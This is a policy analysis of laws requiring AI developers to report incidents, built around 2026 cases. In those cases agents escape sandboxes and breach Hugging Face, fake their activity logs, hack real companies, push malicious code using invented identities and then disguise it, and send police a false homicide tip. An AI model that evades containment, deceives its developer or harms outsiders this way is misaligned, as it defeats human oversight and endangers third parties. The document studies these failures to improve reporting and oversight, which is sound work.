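At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had told Claude something false about its surroundings. But in a September assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring problems in the models themselves. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. A company's honest first account of an incident can therefore be partly wrong about the cause.

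### The AISI test

AISI is a government body that tests other organisations' models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its cyber tests took what AISI calls unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and later identified 19 actions, across ten of those runs, that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

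AISI's sandboxes kept the agents away from its internal systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, and AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed one.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code. AISI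 found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, and says one could have caught the behaviour sooner. It notified GitHub, contacted other affected parties and published its report, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates to 4 August. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

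The misconduct began four days after OpenAI's public warning. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This suggests that one organisation's disclosure may not promptly protect the others.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

In October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases. In one, on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. Both Anthropic and the police confirmed this, according to *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, 2026).

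The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the safeguard was a list of prohibitions that barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

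Nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks. The notification email went to the police department's spam folder, and Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police did not pass the tip on for investigation, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

An Anthropic model had also filed 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the incomplete applications after practice environments failed to load. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches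 spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

The public heard about the visa forms from a State Department official, whom Axios quoted on 9 October. Anthropic published its own report late that day, confirming the Philadelphia case but giving no details about the other government agencies. Some of the affected parties had asked Anthropic not to name them, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic's report also covered models that exploited flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions on data. Some of these cases occurred in Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring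 reliably catches such behaviour.

These cases also show how narrow Anthropic's July search was. The first visa application and the Philadelphia tip came before the search began. But Anthropic was reviewing its cybersecurity tests, because OpenAI's problem had occurred in that kind of test, and filling in web forms is a different kind of task. Another 19 visa applications followed in August.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

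The table dates detection to the day the organisation running the model noticed the problem. Where a source gives only a month or part of a month, the gap is approximate.

| Event | When it happened | Detection | Notice to those affected | From event to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 8 days | 1 day |
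| Claude models break into three companies | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with two of the three reached | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Agents in AISI's test target outsiders | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | Up to 3 days | Up to 7 days |
| Claude files a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October | 72 days | Up to 11 days |
| Claude files one visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | About 4 months | 1 to 2 weeks |
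| Claude files 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 weeks |

OpenAI's eight days would be nearly eight weeks if counted from 26 May, when its agents first gained unintended internet access through the software server. The company understood what they were doing only after 19 July. The table also omits failures that nobody has found or that organisations have not disclosed, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

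### Was it just bad engineering?

Someone who thinks the minimum is enough can say that these organisations did not meet it, and that the remedy is to do the engineering properly. Anthropic ran hacking tests without checking whether the machines were connected to the internet, and they were. AISI left the connection open on purpose and had nobody watching the runs live. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents were using a server in ways nobody intended, but let the run continue. The federal Key Practices, published in October, call for approved lists of network addresses, tested monitors and automatic shutdown, which would have addressed much of this.

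OpenAI's own analysis somewhat supports this view. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this incident, and the next failure may look different.

The table also supports this side, because most of the delay came before detection, and a developer cannot report something it has not noticed. Once the organisations had noticed, they contacted those affected within about two weeks. A legal deadline might have shortened those two weeks, but it would not directly have shortened the months before detection.

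The events of early July are harder to blame on carelessness alone. OpenAI is a large company, and its security team was actively working on the problem. It had found the compromised server, rebuilt it and blocked the known route, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming. Stopping the tests for longer would have helped, and somebody should have connected the May and June warnings. But Mills reports that some AI executives and safety researchers have limited confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour, because they would have to anticipate every route a model might try. Other researchers told Mills that parts of the Hugging Face episode have simple fixes. Both groups are probably right, since simple fixes can prevent many failures but not all of them.

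### Could the developers have known?

Developers can sometimes discover on their own that their safeguards have failed, so supporters of disclosure go too far when they conclude that a developer cannot know this until an outsider speaks up or a competitor's disclosure prompts it to look. AISI caught its agents with its own monitoring within three days. OpenAI's alert on 19 July was also internal, and the Hugging Face credentials its responders found would probably have led them to the victim even if Hugging Face had said nothing publicly.

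A weaker version of the claim fits Anthropic's July search very well. Anthropic's own records contained evidence of the three intrusions, in one case since April. But Anthropic believed that its tests had no internet access, so it had little reason to search those records for attacks on real companies. The two companies it reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI's statement gave Anthropic a reason to look, and it found all three incidents within two days. This is the best evidence for disclosure in the series, because it is hard to see what else would have prompted the search that week. Better monitoring could have caught the intrusions earlier, but a developer confident in its containment is likely to consider such monitoring less urgent.

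The warning had limited benefit, since it did not stop AISI's test four days later and led Anthropic to search only the kind of test that had gone wrong at OpenAI. A fuller and earlier account might have helped more. If OpenAI had told other developers in May or June that its agents were getting onto the internet and leaving messages for each other, Anthropic and AISI would have had weeks to check their own arrangements, though it is impossible to know whether they would have done so.

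### What voluntary disclosure proves

The organisations made all of these disclosures voluntarily. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that state law arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach. The White House declared notification "not optional" only on 9 October, after Anthropic had come forward.

Opponents of a new duty can fairly cite this record. Anthropic's July disclosure is their best example. The victims it contacted did not know what had happened, no outsider was asking, and Anthropic could probably have stayed silent. It told them within three days and the public within a week, and it urged other laboratories to search their own records. OpenAI's disclosure is a weaker example. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation,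 so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long.

But voluntary disclosure also let each company decide how much to tell and when. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI had left open that month, including whether it had seen similar incidents before. The public learned on 26 August that it had.

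## Which events a developer must report

Every incident-reporting law has a trigger, the legal test that decides whether a developer has to report an event. The law's deadlines and penalties don't apply to events that fail the test. The triggers in force in 2026 left out most of the year's known incidents. Companies therefore still decide how, when and what to report after their agents break out, as Fischer and Presta observed in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November 2026.

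### California's four categories

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the New York and Illinois laws define the term identically. The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce in full, has four categories:

| Category | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them | Death or bodily injury |
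| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from that risk |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take a listed form, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's control. The text in AGORA excludes some risks, including those that come from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

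*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that amendments narrowed the bill by adding the words "death or bodily injury" to weight theft and loss of control. Without those words, a developer would have had to report either event even if it hurt no one. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the United States, SB 53 as enacted would require the developer to tell California only if the theft led to a death or an injury.

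Arnold and Llerena object that if developers report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little it would not already know. They are mostly right, though a report could still reveal that an AI model was the cause, which might not be obvious from the damage. Legislators also knew that the trigger would rarely apply at first. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

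### The Hugging Face breach under California's test

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. An event must meet all three elements of that category. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident in July and found it uncertain, for each element, whether the incident met it.

To meet this requirement, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like deception but could also be described as using every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence arrived in late August, when the outside reviewers found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according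 to Mission Local. Faking a log that the developer relies on is close to what most people would call deceiving the developer.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this requirement as ruling out a duty to report, because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. The test was meant to elicit hacking against set targets in a closed environment, and as far as they know, nobody designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the statute, which excludes tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception, although OpenAI could argue that escaping from a sandbox is also a kind of hacking.

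Finally, the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss, which is far less severe than an event that kills 50 people. Autonomous hacking ability increases the potential consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in capability.

A reasonable argument on the other side is that the statute lists evading the developer's control as a form of catastrophe, and these agents found a new way out within about a day of OpenAI resuming its tests. The definition also does not give a baseline for "increased", so a company that already believed its model could hack this well might say that the breach demonstrated no increase.

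California officials decided the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Mission Local also reported that the law did not cover the incidents Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which models got into other organisations' systems. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

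### The same breach under EU law

The EU's trigger is the "serious incident", an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

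This definition is much wider than California's list, because one seriously ill person or one badly damaged building could be enough. But all four kinds of incident require actual harm, so, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the definition leaves out near misses. It also has no counterpart to California's deception category, so if a model faked its logs but harmed nobody, the developer might have to report it in California but not in the EU.

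The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, though its home state had not required a report.

Sources disagree on whether EU law required the breach to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the duty, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear how that rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects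 real systems. If the exemption depends on what the developer planned, it covers closed tests even when containment fails. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, by October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks, and lawyers were still arguing about the Act's reach.

It is also unclear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no report on two other incidents from May. In one, agents that were allowed to read a German website but not post on it got around its restrictions and used it as a message board, leaving about 18,000 messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In the other, independent researchers found that agents had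 targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the German website incident. A Commission spokesman discussing it on 7 September said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he may have meant the one about Hugging Face. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly. That inference seems fair, though the definition somewhat supports a narrow reading, since it is hard to identify serious harm to property or to anyone's rights in 18,000 unwanted posts.

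### Knowing the answer before the investigation

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the state laws are circular. A developer has to report an event only if it involved deception and showed increased catastrophic risk, but in many cases nobody can establish those facts without an investigation. Reports are supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense to require it first.

The evidence about the faked logs, for example, bears directly on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The reviewers published it on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow told legislators that the breach did not qualify, and they had it only because OpenAI chose to give them access. Their findings might not have changed the state's answer, because the element of catastrophic risk would still be doubtful.

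If a developer investigates thoroughly and learns the facts, it then has to report, so the duty is only delayed. But a company that restarts its servers without investigating may never learn that its model deceived it.

New York's version deals with part of the problem. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report once it has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, or once it has learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one did. The developer therefore cannot wait for certainty, but it still has to form a reasonable belief about every element of such an incident, including catastrophic risk.

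Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through California's reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and New York plans to accept such reports too. These reports are less helpful than they might be, because a victim usually knows even less than the developer about what the model was doing. For example, when Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible.

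A better trigger would depend on facts that staff can see on the first day. By 20 July OpenAI knew that its agents had accessed the internet without permission and had stored another company's credentials. Staff can establish facts like these without judging what the agents intended or how likely a catastrophe has become.

### Wider triggers on offer

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, even when nobody is hurt. They would also require developers to report the information most likely to change what governments and the public believe about risk, including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. This aim is sensible, but it would make a vague legal test because developers would have to guess what would surprise a regulator. Arnold and Llerena accept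 that an agency would need power to write and revise the detailed rules.

The control incident defined in the voluntary federal Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA would be a more precise trigger for reporting. It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that breach "explicit or implicit" limits. The definition covers actions during development, testing or use, even if they affect no one outside the company. An agent could also cause a control incident without breaching any computer's security, for example by making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders without permission or moving machinery in ways it should not.

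If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the attack itself does not count as the main cause of a control incident. The definition also excludes the theft of a model's weights by a person, because the AI system has to be the source of the problem. A law that used only this definition would therefore cover a very wide range of agent misbehavior but not theft by people.

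The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. They list scoring the severity of incidents as future work, so "significant" has no agreed scale.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Extending the duty to internal use would close the gap in Europe's rules on closed tests. It would also cover unreleased models, which Arnold and Llerena expect to be more capable than public ones and often to run with fewer safeguards.

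### OpenAI's proposal

In an August post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to widen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

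In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief proposed adding a duty to notify affected organisations (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A developer would have to send an organisation prompt written notice if, during development or evaluation, a model both circumvented the organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but was still working out which ones.

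This trigger has two advantages: the developer does not have to judge intent or catastrophic risk, and the person who most needs the warning receives it. But OpenAI defined it narrowly, to fit the accident it had just had. The developer notifies the victim and not any authority, so a regulator might not see a pattern across several victims. The words "development or evaluation" may leave out an employee's everyday use of a model, which was the setting for some of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October. The proposal also protects only other organisations, so it would not cover OpenAI's own customers, such as the ChatGPT users whose images its agents leaked.

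Reactions to the August request were mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, teased OpenAI about its earlier conduct but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

### Representative Moran's bill

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, goes much further. Its text dates from 23 June, before the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce designates to report several kinds of activity once they know or reasonably believe it has occurred.

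One kind of reportable event is behaviour in which a model tries, successfully or not, to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access. The bill excludes behaviour that appears solely because a test was designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would behave in production. This exclusion is much narrower than California's. The bill also covers theft of weights, and attempted theft if the developer judges that the attempt had a credible prospect of success.

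Other parts of the trigger concern a model's capabilities and apply even if no incident has occurred. A developer would have to report that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also have to report evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The government would then learn of a danger before anything went wrong, and the incident-reporting law would become more like a register of dangerous capabilities.

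The bill counts an event as a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as a third party's action or luck. If an agent tries to enter a restricted system and the developer's access controls block it, the developer doesn't have to report a near miss. It does have to report one if the system was left open, serious harm was reasonably likely, and the agent stopped only by chance. This rule sensibly excludes many routine blocked attempts, but it also excludes some useful cases. If three of a developer's safeguards fail and a fourth stops the agent, the developer doesn't have to report the event as a near miss, even though other developers would want to know about the failures.

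### What each trigger would have caught

The table applies these triggers to the incidents of 2026. Except for California's own answer on Hugging Face, each entry is a judgement about how the trigger's wording would have applied if the trigger had been binding and had covered the models involved.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's notice duty | Moran's bill | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
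| OpenAI agents reach the internet and take over an internal server, May to July | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents post on a German website | No | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude models break into three companies | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Agents in AISI's test target outsiders | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
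| Claude sends police a false tip | No | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Claude files visa applications | No | No | Probably not | Probably |

The early events at OpenAI matter most here because they happened before the breach. Moran's bill would have required OpenAI to report the unintended internet access within seven days of its staff noticing it in late May. That report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's own proposal, the company would not have had to notify anyone, because the server was its own. An official might have filed the early report and done nothing, but only the bill's wider trigger could have produced a warning in time to act on it.

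Anthropic's three intrusions are harder to classify than they look, because the exercises told the models to break into a company. Permission to attack a fictional company probably does not extend to a real one, especially for the model that continued after recognising that its target was real. A lawyer could still argue that the models were following instructions, or that the test was designed to elicit break-ins.

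A stranger's vigilance prevented harm from the malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted in AISI's test, so the incident fits Moran's near-miss clause well if the harm would have been serious enough. Anthropic, as the model's developer, would have had to report the incident after AISI told the company what had happened.

Whether the false police tip fits the federal definition depends heavily on the word "implicit". Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so Claude broke no explicit rule, but most people would say that inventing evidence about a homicide was outside the task.

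### The case for a narrow trigger

Supporters of a narrow trigger can point out that companies were already reviewing tens of thousands of episodes this autumn. Arnold and Llerena cite the evaluation organisation METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Moran's bill has no severity threshold for attempts to deceive evaluators, so if read literally, it could require developers to report a large share of these cheating attempts. A regulator that receives thousands of reports about models cheating on programming exercises may overlook a report about a power station.

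The number of reports would depend heavily on how developers count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem whether repeated failures are one incident or many. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, which could mean one report or 700. Requiring one report per underlying cause would probably remove most of the excess reports without hiding much.

Another objection is cost. OpenAI said its new safeguards for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones. But these costs come mostly from containing and monitoring models, and a short report adds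 little. The thresholds in the state laws also exempt most small firms. Deciding whether an event qualifies may well be the expensive part of reporting, and a narrow trigger can cost more to apply than a wide one because lawyers could argue for weeks about whether a model demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Engineers can usually tell whether an agent reached a network it was supposed to be kept off.

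Supporters of requiring near-miss reports argue that a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster without the victims. Other industries, especially aviation, have long collected such reports. Opponents can answer that AI agents test boundaries constantly, so there is no obvious limit to what counts as a near miss. One compromise is to require reports of serious events and make reports of the rest voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

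Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice 1,000 anomalies a year, 10 of them important, and an agency has enough staff to examine 30 reports properly. If developers must report only events that cause serious harm, they file four reports, three of them about important events. The agency examines all four but never learns of the other seven important events.

Under a wide trigger, developers file 300 reports, covering nine of the ten important events. If the agency picks 30 reports at random, it will find 0.9 important events on average. It holds three times as many important reports as before but finds fewer of them.

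The result changes if the agency can sort the reports before examining them. If a quick first reading gets six of the nine important reports into the 30 it examines, the agency finds twice as many as it would under the narrow trigger. It needs only three of the nine to break even, which means sorting a bit more than three times better than chance. That seems achievable, since a report about stolen credentials looks different from one about cheating on an exercise. A trigger of middling width might not need any sorting. If it produced 60 reports, seven of them important, a random 30 would contain 3.5 important ones on average. The volume of reports is therefore a good argument against combining a very wide trigger with an agency that cannot sort, but a weak argument for requiring death or injury.

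The objection about incentives is harder to answer. A developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less. A trigger that requires serious harm weakens that incentive, because somebody will usually notice the harm whether or not the developer looks for it. Anthropic searched its test records in July without any legal duty to report the results. If a very wide trigger had applied, its lawyers might have preferred a smaller search.

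In the example, suppose the wide trigger made developers look half as hard, so that they noticed 500 anomalies, five of them important. They would file 150 reports, of which 4.5 on average would be important. If the agency sorted as well as before, picking out two-thirds of the important reports, it would find three, no more than under the narrow trigger.

Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in duties that depend on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a developer can avoid reporting by assessing less. California's rule on internal use has this weakness because it requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for assessments, and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports so that nobody is punished for finding problems. OpenAI's August request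 would help in a similar way, because a legal duty to monitor models during training and testing would mean developers could not lawfully avoid reporting by ending that monitoring.

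## How fast, to whom and in what detail

Once an event meets the trigger, the developer has to get a report to somebody who can use it while it is still useful. OpenAI did this badly in Australia in 2026. After discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

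### The deadlines

| Regime | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
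| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Moran's bill (not enacted) | Any reportable activity | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing |

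The deadlines in New York and Illinois apply from 1 January 2027. In California and New York, developers send the 24-hour report to the authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police, so that the warning reaches someone who can act on it.

The EU Code, which Kodama and Chen summarise, allows two days to report a disrupted power grid and ten to report a death. An early report of a disruption can help officials limit it if it is still spreading. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is a little odd, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. The European Commission has said that the definition includes them, but Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance is not binding.

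Under Moran's bill, the report goes to the Secretary of Commerce, who must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Secretary 48 hours to do so after receiving a report of imminent or continuing serious harm, and 30 days for other reports.

### When the clock starts

A deadline can run from the event, from the moment the developer notices it, or from the moment the developer confirms that it qualifies as reportable. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts at least three such starting points in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the tip more than two months after its model had sent it.

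The starting point can matter much more than the number of days. Suppose that a law had covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's report would have been due on these dates:

| Clock starts | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, when the agents break in | 14 July | 26 July |
| 19 July, when OpenAI's monitor raises an alert | 22 July | 3 August |
| 26 August, when reviewers publish evidence that agents faked their logs | 29 August | 10 September |

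Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days, while counting the deadline from the break-in instead of from the evidence of deception brings it forward by 46 days.

Starting the reporting period at the event is impractical, though, because developers can't report what they haven't noticed. Under that rule, a developer that found an old breach in its records would already have broken the law, and might prefer to keep quiet. Starting the period at confirmation lets the developer set its own deadline by deciding how long to investigate. OpenAI's month of silence in Australia shows how long an investigation can take.

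Detection is the best of these starting points, but the deadline never starts to run if the developer doesn't detect the incident. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), many researchers at the frontier companies think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Neither a 72-hour nor a 15-day deadline has any effect on an escape that nobody noticed, so a reporting deadline depends on a duty to monitor.

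California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". This could mean discovering the event or discovering that the event meets the definition, which might happen weeks later. New York and Moran's bill avoid some of this ambiguity by starting the period when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

Officials also need a way to check whether a developer reported on time. Moran's bill requires the report to include the date the developer discovered the problem. New York's form has a field for the date of the incident but not for the date of discovery, so an official could not tell from the form alone whether the developer had met the 72-hour deadline.

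### What a short form leaves out

According to the New York State Senate's published text of the statute, the New York form has four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Members of the public can use the same form, which is a good reason to keep it simple.

But a developer could complete this form truthfully and still tell the state very little. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have given the dates, cited the relevant part of the definition, and written that agents in a hacking test had left their sandbox and entered another company's servers. An official reading the form would not have learned that OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, because no item on the form covers earlier warnings.

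Arnold and Llerena collected the questions that outsiders were asking about the breach in July, some of them posed by the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. The short form has no field for most of them:

- How hard was the sandbox to escape, and had the developer secured it adequately?
- What prompts and incentives did the agents have?
- How did the models' safeguards differ from those on public models?
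- How did the developer detect the breach, and how long after it began?
- How much effort did it take to stop the agents?
- Had the developer seen similar incidents before?
- How soon did it tell the people affected?
- Is any of the harm continuing?
- When will the developer restart the tests, and with what new safeguards?

The answers affect how worried anyone should be. If the sandbox had an obvious flaw, the remedy is better engineering. But if the agents escaped a well-built sandbox, other developers' sandboxes are probably unsafe too.

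An incident report under the EU Code must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, any patterns the developer found while monitoring the model in use, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, also lists the harm caused, the parties affected and the model's part in the incident. Developers must keep the documentation for at least five years.

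Moran's bill would require more detail than New York but less than the EU. A developer would have to describe any safeguard failure or other cause, and any national security implications, but only to the extent that it knew of them when it filed.

No fixed list will cover everything, because officials often won't know which details matter until after a serious event, so Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to investigate. But a question about earlier incidents would be easy to add to any form, and in July it would have been the most useful question.

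### What each recipient can do

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. This is good advice for AI, because a report can go to a regulator, a security agency, the people affected or the public, and each needs different things from it.

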